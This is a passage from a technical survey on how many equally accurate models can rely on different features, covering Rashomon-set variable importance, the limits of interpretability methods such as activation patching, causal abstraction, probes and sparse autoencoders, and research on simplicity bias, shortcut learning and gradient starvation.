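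### The choice of margin and class

The range depends on how much extra error an analyst allows. Suppose the lesion always predicts the label correctly, but the marker disagrees with the lesion in a fraction q = 5% of training scans, with extra and missing markers equally common. Reliance on the lesion is then w²/2 + qw(1 − w), and reliance on the marker is (1 − w)²(1/2 − q). As before, a margin of ε allows weights w of at least 1 − √(ε/q).

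| Margin of squared error | Reliance on the lesion | Reliance on the marker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.41 to 0.50 | 0 to 0.005 |
| 0.005 | 0.24 to 0.50 | 0 to 0.045 |
| 0.05 | 0 to 0.50 | 0 to 0.45 |

Every good model relies mainly on the lesion when the margin is smallest, but a good model can ignore it when the margin is largest. The data are the same in all three rows, so an analyst who reports one range should say why that margin is the right one. Reporting ranges for several margins would be safer, and Fisher and colleagues plot their COMPAS ranges for many.

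The class of models is also a choice. Nothing in the original lesion data requires w to be between 0 and 1. The model 3L − 2M also gives the right answer for every training scan, and its reliance on the lesion is 3²/2 = 4.5. Without a limit on the weights, the range would have no upper end. The choice of class affected the COMPAS results too. Because Fisher and colleagues had limited how complex the models could be, no model in the class, accurate or not, had a reliance above the 3.61 in the table. They acknowledge that COMPAS itself may rely more on those variables.

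They also tested the case where the class is wrong by fitting linear models to simulated data with a curved relationship. When the curvature was moderate, intervals based on model class reliance still contained the true reliance as often as intended, while intervals from a standard method began to miss it too often. The intervals based on model class reliance were typically two to four times as wide as the standard ones. With stronger curvature both methods failed, and larger samples generally made the failures worse because the intervals narrowed around a wrong value.

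### Adding the uncertainty of the sample

The set of good models can change a great deal when the data change slightly. Donnelly and colleagues showed this with 500 bootstrap samples of a dataset of 124 cases, each made by drawing 124 cases at random with repetition. The number of good models varied from ten to more than ten thousand. One variable's importance across the good models ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one sample and from 0.33 to 0.36 in another. An analyst would conclude from the first sample that good models can do without the variable, but from the second that it is essential.

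Their Rashomon importance distribution takes this instability into account. The analyst draws many bootstrap samples, finds all the good models for each and measures how important a given variable is to every one. For any value k, the distribution is

the average over samples of (number of good models with importance at most k) / (number of good models).

A variable then has a whole distribution of importance, from which the analyst can report an average or an interval.

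Donnelly and colleagues tested the method on four simulated problems in which they knew how the outcome was generated. The method and four of those they compared it with separated the relevant variables from the irrelevant ones without error. In a harder test, they checked whether an interval from one training set contained the true importance calculated on new datasets. The new method's intervals did so about 95% of the time, while each of the other methods had at least one variable for which its intervals almost never did.

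They also looked for genes that predict high levels of HIV activity in infected cells, using 14,614 cells from two donors. The gene LINC00486 ranked first, with a 78.4% probability of having an importance above zero. Three other highly ranked genes were already known to be linked to HIV, which supports the method. In 96.2% of the bootstrap samples, however, the range of importance for LINC00486 included zero, so good models usually did not need the gene. This counts against the paper's claim that the result is strong evidence that LINC00486 is necessary for good models. It is more accurate to say that most good models use the gene, which is a sensible reason to study it in the laboratory.

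Reporting a distribution also requires deciding how to count models. If the models in the lesion example are spread evenly over w, half of them have a reliance on the lesion below 0.125. If they are spread evenly over w², half have a reliance below 0.25. The models are the same in both cases, and their reliance ranges from 0 to 0.5. For a finite set of trees, the analyst can count the trees, but the count does not measure how likely training is to produce each one.

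Donnelly and colleagues connect the distribution to the process that generated the data by assuming that models close to that process in error are also close to it in variable importance. They argue that this is realistic for linear models, among others. The assumption fails in the lesion example, where all the models have the same error as a process that depends only on the lesion, but their reliance on the lesion ranges from 0 to 0.5.

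### A factor nobody recorded

Even a complete set of good models contains only models that use recorded variables. In the earlier example of omitted-variable bias, X had no effect on the outcome but was correlated with an unrecorded factor U, and the best coefficient for X was 1. If X has a variance of 1, a linear model with coefficient c has a squared error (c − 1)² above the minimum, and its reliance on X, measured as a difference, is 2c. If good models are those with an error within 0.01 of the minimum, c is between 0.9 and 1.1, so reliance ranges from 1.8 to 2.2. A model that also had access to U could ignore X completely, even though this range looks like firm evidence that X matters.

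Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, extend the approach to this problem with a method called UNIVERSE. They want to know how important a recorded variable would be to the best predictor that could see everything, including the unrecorded factor. If that factor has a fixed value, the best predictor becomes a sub-model that needs only the recorded variables. The method assumes that all these sub-models belong to the chosen class, and the analyst must supply two further limits:

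- a limit on error, which every sub-model must meet when it makes predictions for the whole population;
- a limit τ on how much a variable's importance to a sub-model can differ between the cases that the sub-model fits and all the other cases.

The first limit ensures that every sub-model is in a large enough Rashomon set. The second is necessary because the analyst doesn't know which cases belong to which sub-model and has to measure importance on all of them together. With at least a chosen probability, the true importance is then between

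(lowest importance in the set) − τ − α and (highest importance in the set) + τ + α,

where α allows for sampling error. The method also enlarges the set slightly to allow for sampling error and for the penalty on complex models.

An example from the paper's appendix shows the uses and limits of the bounds. A, B, C and a hidden U are independent coin tosses, each 0 or 1. If U is 0, the outcome is 1 when A and B differ. If U is 1, the outcome is 1 when A and C differ. Without U, the best possible accuracy is 75%, which a model can reach by comparing A with either B or C. Someone who removes B and retrains will therefore lose no accuracy and may conclude that B is irrelevant.

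Shuffling B would raise the error of the predictor that sees U by 0.25, which is within the range over the best models, 0 to 0.25. But for the model that compares A with B, the importance of B is 0.5 when U is 0 and 0 when U is 1, so τ has to be 0.5. Even with unlimited data, the guaranteed bounds are therefore −0.5 to 0.75, which are too wide to show that B matters.

Donnelly and colleagues tested UNIVERSE on four real datasets, about reoffending, college dropout, credit and wine. They split each dataset in two, fitted a different decision tree to each half and replaced the real outcomes with the trees' predictions. The unrecorded factor was which half a case came from. The bounds contained the true importance in more than the intended 80% of trials, but could fail if any of the corrections was left out. The researchers gave the method the correct values of both limits, which an analyst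 with real data would not know. The experiments therefore confirm the mathematics but do not show that people can choose the limits well.

It may be more practical to ask how large a hidden influence would have to be to change a conclusion. Donnelly and colleagues did this for a credit score that lenders buy from outside agencies. On the recorded data, the best model was 71% accurate, and every nearly optimal model relied on the score. If τ is zero, the lower bound on the score's importance reaches zero once the set includes models that are 68% accurate. The score's importance is therefore sensitive to fairly modest assumptions about what is missing. The researchers also suggest that more understandable features could easily replace the score, but the bound shows only that the analysis does not rule this out.

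### Many good models as an advantage

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) argues that a large set of good models is useful because it gives people a choice. Among many models with similar accuracy, there may be one that is simpler or fairer, or one that obeys a sensible rule, such as never lowering the predicted risk when a symptom gets worse. In the lesion example, a hospital could choose w = 1 without doing any worse on the held-out test.

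This conflicts with Breiman's view that accuracy generally requires complexity. His own results suggest that both views can be right, depending on the data. He compared single decision trees, which people can read, with forests that combine many trees. On medical data about diabetes, the single tree had an error rate of 25.3% and the forest 24.2%, so the simpler model was almost as accurate. On letter recognition, the error rates were 12.4% and 3.4%. The claim in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* is mainly about noisy tabular data, where even the best model makes many mistakes, and the diabetes result fits it well.

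In the COMPAS study, the bottom of the range for race and sex was 1.00, so a model could imitate the scores about equally well without using either variable directly. Such a model might be fairer, but someone still has to know which variables are objectionable and which of the remaining ones are proxies. A hospital can choose w = 1 only because doctors know that lesions are signs of disease and markers are not. Having many models to choose from is much less useful when nobody recognises a feature.

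### Large networks

All of this requires access to the set of good models, which is possible only for certain kinds of model. Donnelly and colleagues listed these kinds in 2023, when they published the Rashomon importance distribution, as decision trees, linear models and close relatives of linear models. Even trees take a lot of computation, and the main UNIVERSE experiments used at most eight features from each table and trees no more than three levels deep. Fisher and colleagues called the calculation an open problem for neural networks, and the UNIVERSE paper leaves networks to future work.

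An analyst can train a network several times with different seeds and report the range across those copies, but that range may be much narrower than the range across all good models. In the collage experiment by Teney and colleagues, it would have made the handwritten digit look essential. Shuffling also requires a feature that the analyst can move from one case to another without moving anything else, which is rarely possible with a lesion in an image.

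## The view that intervening inside the network settles the question

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the algorithm that a trained network runs. They propose to change the network's internal state instead of its input. Their main argument is that an engineer can set any number inside the network to a chosen value and rerun the same input as often as necessary. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* criticises much of the field's practice but agrees that this access puts the field in a better position than other sciences.

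In the lesion example, suppose the network computes an internal number l for the lesion and another, m, for the marker, and outputs wl + (1 − w)m. An investigator can then measure w by changing m directly instead of editing the marker in an image. But the investigator has to know which number is m, and the training scans do not show this because l and m are equal on all of them.

### How the experiments work

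A network processes an input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers, called activations, into another. An internal feature is often a direction in the space of these lists, so its value is a weighted sum of many activations. In the simplest intervention, ablation, an investigator sets a component's activations to zero or another uninformative value and records how the output changes.

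Activation patching replaces them with activations from a different input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with a language model that knows where landmarks are:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activations of one component.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but give that component the stored activations.
3. Check whether the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome".

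If it does, the component probably matters for recalling where a landmark is.

Circuit discovery is the search for a subset of a network's components that can produce a behaviour without the rest. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines a circuit's error as the share of inputs on which its output differs from the full network's. Nobody can test every subset of a large network, so researchers usually measure each component's effect separately to decide which to include.

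Causal abstraction starts from a hypothesis about the algorithm a network uses. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of adding two-digit numbers. The algorithm adds the ones digits, adds the tens digits and carries a one if necessary. There is a carry in 27 + 64 = 91 but not in 18 + 11 = 29, so copying the missing carry from the second sum into the first would give 81. If a network uses this algorithm, an investigator should be able to find something in its activations that has the same effect when copied from one sum to the other. This copying is called an interchange intervention, and interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

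The carry might not correspond to a single unit, so researchers often look for it with distributed alignment search. This method learns an alignment map, a reversible change of coordinates for the activations, to make interchange interventions on a chosen coordinate succeed as often as possible. The map is usually a rotation, so each new coordinate is a direction in the original space.

### What the evidence supports in the case of refusal

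Joshi and colleagues use a language model's refusal of harmful requests to show which conclusions different experiments support. They match the experiments to Pearl's three kinds of question.

A researcher can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from one layer's activations whether the model will refuse a request. If the probe is accurate, refusal is decodable from that layer, but the model may not use that layer's information to produce the refusal. An earlier layer could encode another concept that affects both the activations and the refusal, making that concept a confounder inside the network.

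In a steering experiment, a researcher might add a direction to a model's activations and find that the model refuses more often. This shows that the change affects refusal on the prompts tested, but not that the direction is the model's only mechanism for refusing, or that steering will work against a new jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's safeguards.

When a jailbreak succeeds on a single prompt, a researcher can look for a change in activations that would have made the model refuse. Finding one supports a counterfactual claim about that run, but not about other prompts.

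Joshi and colleagues consider most counterfactual claims about language models hard to verify. Researchers can rerun a prompt with an edited activation, but they usually want to know something less specific than the result of that edit, such as whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful. If they edit one layer, later layers may still receive the original information by other routes, so the answer can depend on whether they change those routes too.

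They also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the experiments behind them. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence. Some papers, for example, used a patching result to claim that a component "encodes" a concept or that they had found "the" circuit. This was a pilot study that depended on how annotators interpreted ordinary verbs, so the proportion is only a rough estimate.

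### Two pathways to the same output

A network can also have several routes to the same output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* analyses the smallest example. The input X is 0 or 1, two internal units copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one of the units is 1:

A = X, B = X, Y = A or B.

The output always equals X. To test a circuit, the investigator sets the units outside it to 0. The circuit {A} then outputs A and {B} outputs B, both of which equal X. The full pair {A, B} also outputs X. Only the empty circuit fails, since it outputs 0 even when X is 1. So three circuits have zero error.

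Preferring small circuits rules out {A, B} but gives no reason to choose {A} over {B}. Swapping the two units leaves the network unchanged, so any rule that treats them alike will rate both circuits equally.

Setting the units separately does distinguish the circuits. In the table, intervening on a unit outside a circuit does not change the circuit's prediction, because that unit stays at 0.

| | Output with no intervention | Output when X = 0 and A is set to 1 | Output when X = 0 and B is set to 1 |
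|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | X | 1 | 1 |
| {A} | X | 1 | 0 |
| {B} | X | 0 | 1 |
| {A, B} | X | 1 | 1 |

Only {A, B} matches the network in every column. The preference for small circuits had therefore excluded the right answer.

Interchange interventions lead to the same conclusion. Suppose we hypothesize that the network stores X in one place and copies it to the output. If A is that place, copying A from a run with X = 0 into a run with X = 1 should change the output to 0, but the output stays at 1 because B is still 1. The other three combinations of runs give the predicted result, so the accuracy for A alone is 75% if all four are equally common. Copying A and B together gives 100%.

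This is a case of overdetermination, in which several causes are each sufficient for the same effect. The lesion example included a model of this kind, which gave the same output when either the lesion or the marker was removed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a similar finding in language models by McGrath and colleagues. When they ablated an important component, other components compensated, which they called the hydra effect. An ablation that leaves the output unchanged is therefore weak evidence that the network does not normally use the component. Joshi and colleagues point out that patching, in turn, can show that changing a component is sufficient to change the output, but not that the component is necessary.

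*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes overdetermination from underspecification, which affects probes just as it affects other trained models. Many probes can fit the same activations equally well, and the usual remedy is to restrict the choice, for instance to simple probes. With overdetermination, both routes really exist, and the remedy is to make more informative interventions. Those interventions are obvious in this example, but in a large network a backup route may become active only in certain contexts, and the investigator does not know in advance which interventions will reveal it.

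### Counting explanations in small networks

To find out how many explanations a network can have, Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to search thoroughly. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They tried every circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that agreed with its activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

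They also worked in the other direction, starting from two ways of building XOR out of simpler gates. Both had perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, and together they fitted the network in 159 ways.

The circuit counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. The same method counts three perfect circuits in the two-pathway network, {A}, {B} and {A, B}, although the first two are parts of the third. The 159 mappings are stronger evidence because they passed the more demanding test that singled out {A, B} in that network. The 159 also exclude any mapping contained in a larger one.

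The researchers repeated the experiment with hidden layers of two to five units. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. These figures leave out networks in which the search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping.

Large models might have fewer competing explanations because they perform many tasks with the same units. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as gates were added, but stopped falling at about four. A language model can also be tested on far more varied inputs than a logic gate, which could rule out more explanations. But the problem persisted in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, whose last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid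 circuits. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks differ greatly from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why.

### Tests against random networks

Another check is to repeat the whole analysis on networks with random weights, as Adebayo and colleagues did for saliency maps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a significance test. The investigator trains a probe on the real network and on 100 randomised copies, and calculates

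p = (1 + number of randomised copies that score at least as well)/101.

The smallest possible value is about 0.01.

In one experiment, probes used BERT's activations to predict whether 1,000 sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but their accuracy was not statistically distinguishable at any layer from that of probes on randomised copies of BERT. Even random layers give different words different activations, so a probe can learn which words tend to appear in favourable reviews. The improvement over guessing therefore came largely from the words and the probe, and was not evidence that BERT had learned anything. BERT's advantage over the randomised copies grew in the later layers, so a larger sample might have detected a difference.

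Another set of probes identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, in 500 sentences. Here BERT's middle layers did better than the randomised copies, but the margin was much smaller than their margin over a majority guess.

The last experiment used Pythia-160m, a small language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time the researchers kept the model's original word embeddings and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and the output of the random layers explained about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the embeddings, and by the end of the network they differed from the random networks by about 25 standard deviations. Training had clearly added geographical information, although much of what the probe found was already in the embeddings.

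These tests show whether a network has learned to represent something, which a comparison with guessing does not show. They do not show that the network uses it.

The same problem affects sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to a recognisable concept. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2025 finding by Heap and colleagues that sparse autoencoders produce apparently interpretable features even for language models with random weights.

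Joshi and colleagues add that the list of features need not be unique. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features, and different lists can do this about equally well. Training again with a new random seed could therefore give a different list for the same model.

Even when sparsity favours one answer, it may be the wrong one. Suppose a network represents the lesion and the marker as two directions at right angles, each of length 1, and the two always appear together. With a separate feature for each, the activations add up to 2. A single feature halfway between them needs an activation of only √2, or about 1.41. If the penalty is the sum of the activations, as in the standard method, the autoencoder will merge the lesion and the marker into one feature. An investigator who then switched off this feature could not tell which of the two the network had been using.

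### When the alignment map does the work

Causal abstraction is uninformative if the alignment map can be arbitrarily complicated, even though it tests interventions directly and so might seem safer than probes and autoencoders. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under their assumptions, such a map can perfectly align any algorithm for a task with any network that solves it.

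The proof relies mainly on two properties. Different inputs never produce exactly the same activations, so the activations contain everything about the input. And at every layer, there are some activations that would produce each possible output. A sufficiently flexible map can therefore work out from the activations what the algorithm would answer, and then choose activations that make the network give that answer. The interventions succeed whether or not the network ever uses the algorithm. (The theorem also requires that the possible inputs can be listed and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.)

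Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps on language models from the Pythia family. The task was to complete a sentence that introduces two people, such as Kristi and Juana, and then has one give something to the other. If Kristi is the giver, the right answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names appear. With a flexible map, interchange-intervention accuracy was 100% for models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but a flexible map achieved near-perfect interchange-intervention accuracy both before and after that point.

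Linear maps gave much more sensible results, with accuracy that rose as the model learned the task and approached 100% only at the end of training. This supports the usual practice of restricting the map, but the restriction is an assumption about how networks store information. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks represent some concepts non-linearly, and a linear map would miss those.

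A linear method can also go wrong. Makelov and colleagues show how patching along a direction can create an effect that the network does not normally produce. Suppose prompts P and Q differ along a direction d, which later layers ignore, but have the same value along another direction e, which can change the output. Let their activations, written as (d, e), be (1, 0) for P and (−1, 0) for Q. Patching Q with P's value of d does not change the output, because later layers ignore d. Patching along e does not change it either, because both values are 0.

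Now take the direction halfway between them, v = (1, 1)/√2. The value of P along v is 1/√2 and that of Q is −1/√2, so the difference is √2. Patching adds this difference times v to Q:

(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1).

The output changes because e has changed from 0 to 1. This makes v look like the feature that distinguishes the two prompts, even though in normal operation the network never carried the difference between them to the output by this route.

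Makelov and colleagues found a direction of this kind in a layer that earlier research had judged almost irrelevant to the task with the two names. They also suggest that such directions explain why editing a fact in a language model can work even in a part of the network that does not appear to store the fact. They do not reject patching, however. Elsewhere in the same model, they found a direction for the position of the names and confirmed with further experiments that the model uses it.

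According to *Parasite Features* by Sutter, Yao and colleagues, Wu and colleagues published a reply arguing that a genuine feature can lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so a component of this kind does not make a feature illusory. This is a good objection to rejecting every such direction, but it does not show that v is a genuine feature in the example above, because the part of v that affects the output is the same for both prompts until someone intervenes. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also argue that an explanation found in this way is still useful for predicting and controlling the model.

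*Parasite Features* extends the criticism to cases where later layers use both directions. If one direction separates the inputs and another affects the output, a linear map can combine them even if the network keeps them separate. To demonstrate this, the researchers searched a language model for a feature that should not exist, one that makes a verb plural when the subject is a woman. They found a direction with a strong effect of this kind, although the model does not use plural verbs for individual women.

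Sutter and colleagues obtained a similar result for the carry in two-digit addition, which a benchmark had listed as a plausible feature. In Llama 3.1 8B, a map slightly more flexible than a rotation found a two-dimensional space in which interventions changed the tens digit as predicted. Removing that space reduced the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random two-dimensional spaces left it at 99.12%, with a variation of 0.13 points. The model therefore hardly needed the supposed carry feature. This is strong evidence that the model does not normally use the feature, but not proof, because it may have compensated for the loss, as they acknowledge.

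They also offer a way to spot the problem by checking where ordinary inputs lie in the space. In a genuine case, such as a plural subject that leads to a plural verb, ordinary inputs already lie in the regions that produce the corresponding outputs. For the false gender feature and the supposed carry, the inputs fell into two groups, but the difference between the groups was at right angles to the change that affected the output. An investigator who checked only whether interventions succeed would miss this.

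### Whether one explanation is necessary

Defenders of mechanistic interpretability can accept most of these results. A realist holds that a network runs a particular algorithm whether or not current methods can find it. The two-pathway network, for example, has two routes, and the right interventions show this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does not dispute the realist position, but points out that anyone who claims to have found the true algorithm needs evidence that rules out other candidate algorithms.

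Another reply is that scientists routinely choose the simplest theory that fits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have developed criteria of this kind for explanations of networks. Simplicity can narrow the choice, but in experiments by Méloux and colleagues, more than one explanation remained. They also question whether one extra unit is enough reason to reject an entirely different account of what a network does.

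A third group asks only that interpretability methods be useful. Joshi and colleagues describe a proposal by Nanda and colleagues to judge these methods by their results on well-chosen practical tasks, without asking whether they reveal the model's true structure. Some successes support this approach. For example, concepts extracted from a chess program helped grandmasters improve. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task doesn't guarantee success elsewhere. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and probes built on sparse autoencoders that fail under distribution shift.

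The pragmatic view is reasonable when all the surviving explanations imply the same result for what an engineer plans to do. In the two-pathway network, the circuit {A} is good enough to predict the output. But an engineer who disabled A to stop the behaviour would change nothing. If A and B both carried information about a hospital's marker, the network would still depend on the marker after the engineer disabled A.

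### Which questions have a single answer

Some recent work therefore examines which questions about a network are identifiable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers state the questions an explanation must answer, the kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they measure error. A task is identifiable if exactly one of those explanations has the lowest error, apart from differences the researchers have agreed to ignore. When some explanation answers every question exactly, adding questions can only reduce the number of perfect explanations, as setting A and B separately did.

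By this standard, the effect of a fully specified intervention on a component is identifiable because the investigator can measure it, but the claim that the network carries out a task in that component is not, because other components may be able to carry out the same task. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes a related point about causal abstraction: even if a network and an algorithm respond identically to corresponding interventions, this does not show where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that the same network and algorithm can have more than one alignment map.

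Several answers may be acceptable if they differ in ways that do not matter for the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may require only the group of directions that together represent a concept, while editing one piece of knowledge requires separating it from everything else. They describe a kind of autoencoder that provably achieves this separation under certain assumptions. It learns from pairs of examples that differ in some concepts, and it can recover those concepts if the pairs are varied enough. It cannot separate sentiment from topic, for example, if the two always change together.

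The same difficulty arises with the lesion and the marker. Once an investigator knows which internal number represents the marker, a single intervention shows how much the network depends on it. But to find that number, the investigator needs either some scans in which the marker appears without the lesion or another way to recognise what each number represents.

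## Whether training chooses features predictably, and whether scale helps

When the data don't determine which features a model uses, D'Amour and colleagues attribute the choice to arbitrary details such as the random seed. Other researchers think that gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, has regular biases, and that someone who understood them could predict which feature a network will use. If they are right, copies of a network trained with new seeds will often share a fault, as they did in the collage experiment.

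### Two features at different scales

A linear model is simple enough to work this out exactly. In the lesion example, the output was wL + (1 − w)M, and L and M always agreed in training. Suppose the data record the lesion at scale a and the marker at scale b, so that the inputs are aL and bM. With weights u and v, the output is

u(aL) + v(bM),

and the lesion contributes w = ua.

At each step, gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the model's error multiplied by that weight's input. L and M are equal on every training scan, so the changes in u and v are always in the ratio a to b. If both weights start at zero, then u = ta and v = tb, where t grows until the output for a scan with both features is 1. That happens when t(a² + b²) = 1, so

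w = ua = a²/(a² + b²).

If the marker's scale is three times the lesion's, w is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, and the marker supplies 90% of the output. Making the marker larger has a similar effect to making it brighter, so nine identical marker pixels, each at the lesion's scale, would also supply 90%.

Engineers usually start the weights at small random values instead of zero. With a = 1, b = 3 and starting weights u₀ and v₀, the same calculation gives

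w = 0.1 + 0.9u₀ − 0.3v₀.

If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.01, w varies between seeds by only about 0.01, and nearly every copy depends on the marker for about 90% of its output. If the standard deviation is 0.5, w varies by about 0.47, and the seed matters more than the scale. In this model the scales determine the average and the seed causes variation around it, so the dispute is about which has the larger effect in real networks.

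The value of w also depends on the optimiser. If the optimiser moved every weight by the same amount, regardless of the size of the gradient, w would be a/(a + b), or 25%.

The formula assumes that the two features never disagree. If the lesion always gives the correct diagnosis and the marker disagrees with it in 0.1% of scans, the model with the lowest squared error has w = 1 at any scale. Gradient descent will reach w = 1, but slowly. If half the patients are ill, and extra and missing markers are equally common, it takes over 5,000 times longer to correct errors that require telling the two features apart than errors that either feature could correct. If engineers stop training early, w may still be close to 0.1.

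### Simplicity bias

Features also differ in how complicated a rule they need. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tests how much this matters. It measures a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that feature allows. A feature that is high in one class and low in the other needs only one cut-off, while a feature whose values alternate between the classes in five bands needs four.

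They trained networks on data in which every feature predicted the label perfectly. One simple feature did so with a single cut-off, while many others needed five bands of values. They then shuffled features between cases to see which ones the networks used. Shuffling the simple feature reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all the others at once had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. The networks could learn the banded features, since they reached 100% accuracy when the simple one was missing. The result was the same for three types of network.

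The same happened with images that placed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

In another experiment, the simple feature was right only 95% of the time, while each of the seven-band features was always right. Networks of six sizes still relied on the simple feature and scored about 95% on held-out data. The structural-conflict view does not predict this, because the data favoured the banded features. The result also isn't underspecification in D'Amour and colleagues' sense, because a network that used the banded features would have scored about five points higher on that held-out data. The training procedure must favour simple features strongly enough to outweigh this difference in accuracy.

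This evidence comes from artificial data. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) explains that researchers have used datasets with easily specified features because they lack a general definition of a feature. Researchers also disagree about what "simple" means. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists several proposals, including features that vary slowly across inputs, features that a model with few parameters can learn, and features that a linear probe can read from an untrained network. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) says the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut, the usual name for an easy feature that fails on other data.

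This is a serious problem for anyone who claims that the choice is predictable. If "simple" means "whatever networks learn first", then the claim that networks learn simple features first is true by definition. It becomes a prediction only if we can measure simplicity before training. A linear probe can do this, and it has had some success. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) reports that an earlier study by Hermann and Lampinen gave networks two equally predictive features, and that the networks typically favoured the one a linear probe could read more easily before training.

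### Availability against accuracy

Hermann and colleagues distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They built data with a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was no more reliable, then increased the shortcut's scale. Because the two features were only partly correlated, even the best possible classifier would use the shortcut somewhat. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus that of the best classifier.

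When the two features were equally reliable, networks relied too much on the larger one. When the shortcut was large enough relative to the core feature, they relied mainly on the shortcut even if it was less reliable. Deeper networks had a stronger bias toward the larger feature. Linear models had little bias, which fits the calculation above. Once the features sometimes disagree, there is a single best linear model, and rescaling an input does not change that model's predictions.

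A mathematical analysis of wide two-layer networks also shows that linear networks have no bias, while networks with ReLU units (which output zero for any negative input) favour the larger of two equally predictive features. The analysis relies on several approximations, and the difference appears only in the ninth derivative of the quantity studied, so it is good evidence for the direction of the bias but not for its size.

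The researchers then tried more realistic pictures from Waterbirds, a collection that places water birds and land birds on backgrounds of water or land. The bird itself indicated the label 99% of the time. As the researchers made the background more predictive in training, the networks' accuracy on pictures where bird and background disagreed fell far more than the best classifier's would. Enlarging the birds, or removing patches or colour from the background, improved accuracy on these pictures. Because the researchers changed availability directly, this is better evidence of its effect than finding that networks often use backgrounds.

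*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) proposes a measure of availability for realistic data. It uses a network's kernel, a table of how much a training step on one example changes the output for another. Some patterns of labels fit the kernel well and are quick to learn, and a feature is highly available if its labels match those patterns.

### Why training does not correct the choice later

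A bias towards simple or large features would matter less if networks later learned the better ones. They may not, and one explanation is gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this term for the way frequent features slow the learning of rare ones, and Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) developed the idea in *Gradient Starvation*.

The mechanism depends on cross-entropy, the usual measure of error for classification. Let m be the margin, which is positive when the output favours the right class and grows with the network's confidence. The error on one example is

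log(1 + e^(−m)),

and the force with which that example changes the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m). At m = 0 this is 0.5. Once the marker alone has raised m to 5, it is 0.0067, about 75 times smaller. The same example could still have taught the network about the lesion, but it now has hardly any effect.

Pezeshki and colleagues define starvation as a case in which making one feature stronger reduces the trained network's final response to another. They prove that it occurs for two coupled features of unequal strength, assuming a very wide network that behaves almost linearly during training. They also trained a network to separate two curved groups of points. When a small shift made the groups separable by a straight line, the network ignored one of the two coordinates. Neither longer training nor several standard remedies helped, but a penalty on the square of the output did, which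 prevents an easy feature from raising the margin without limit.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Don't blame Dataset Shift!* that neither simplicity bias nor gradient starvation is a complete account. They point out that simplicity bias describes early training and does not explain why a network fails to learn a more predictive feature later. In their example, the two features are equally simple, and the proof about gradient starvation doesn't apply.

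Puli and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 1,000 cases. Its inputs were a stable feature that always matched the label, a shortcut ten times as large that matched it 90% of the time, and 298 features of random noise. The classifier labeled every training case correctly, but fewer than 40% of the cases in a test set where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time.

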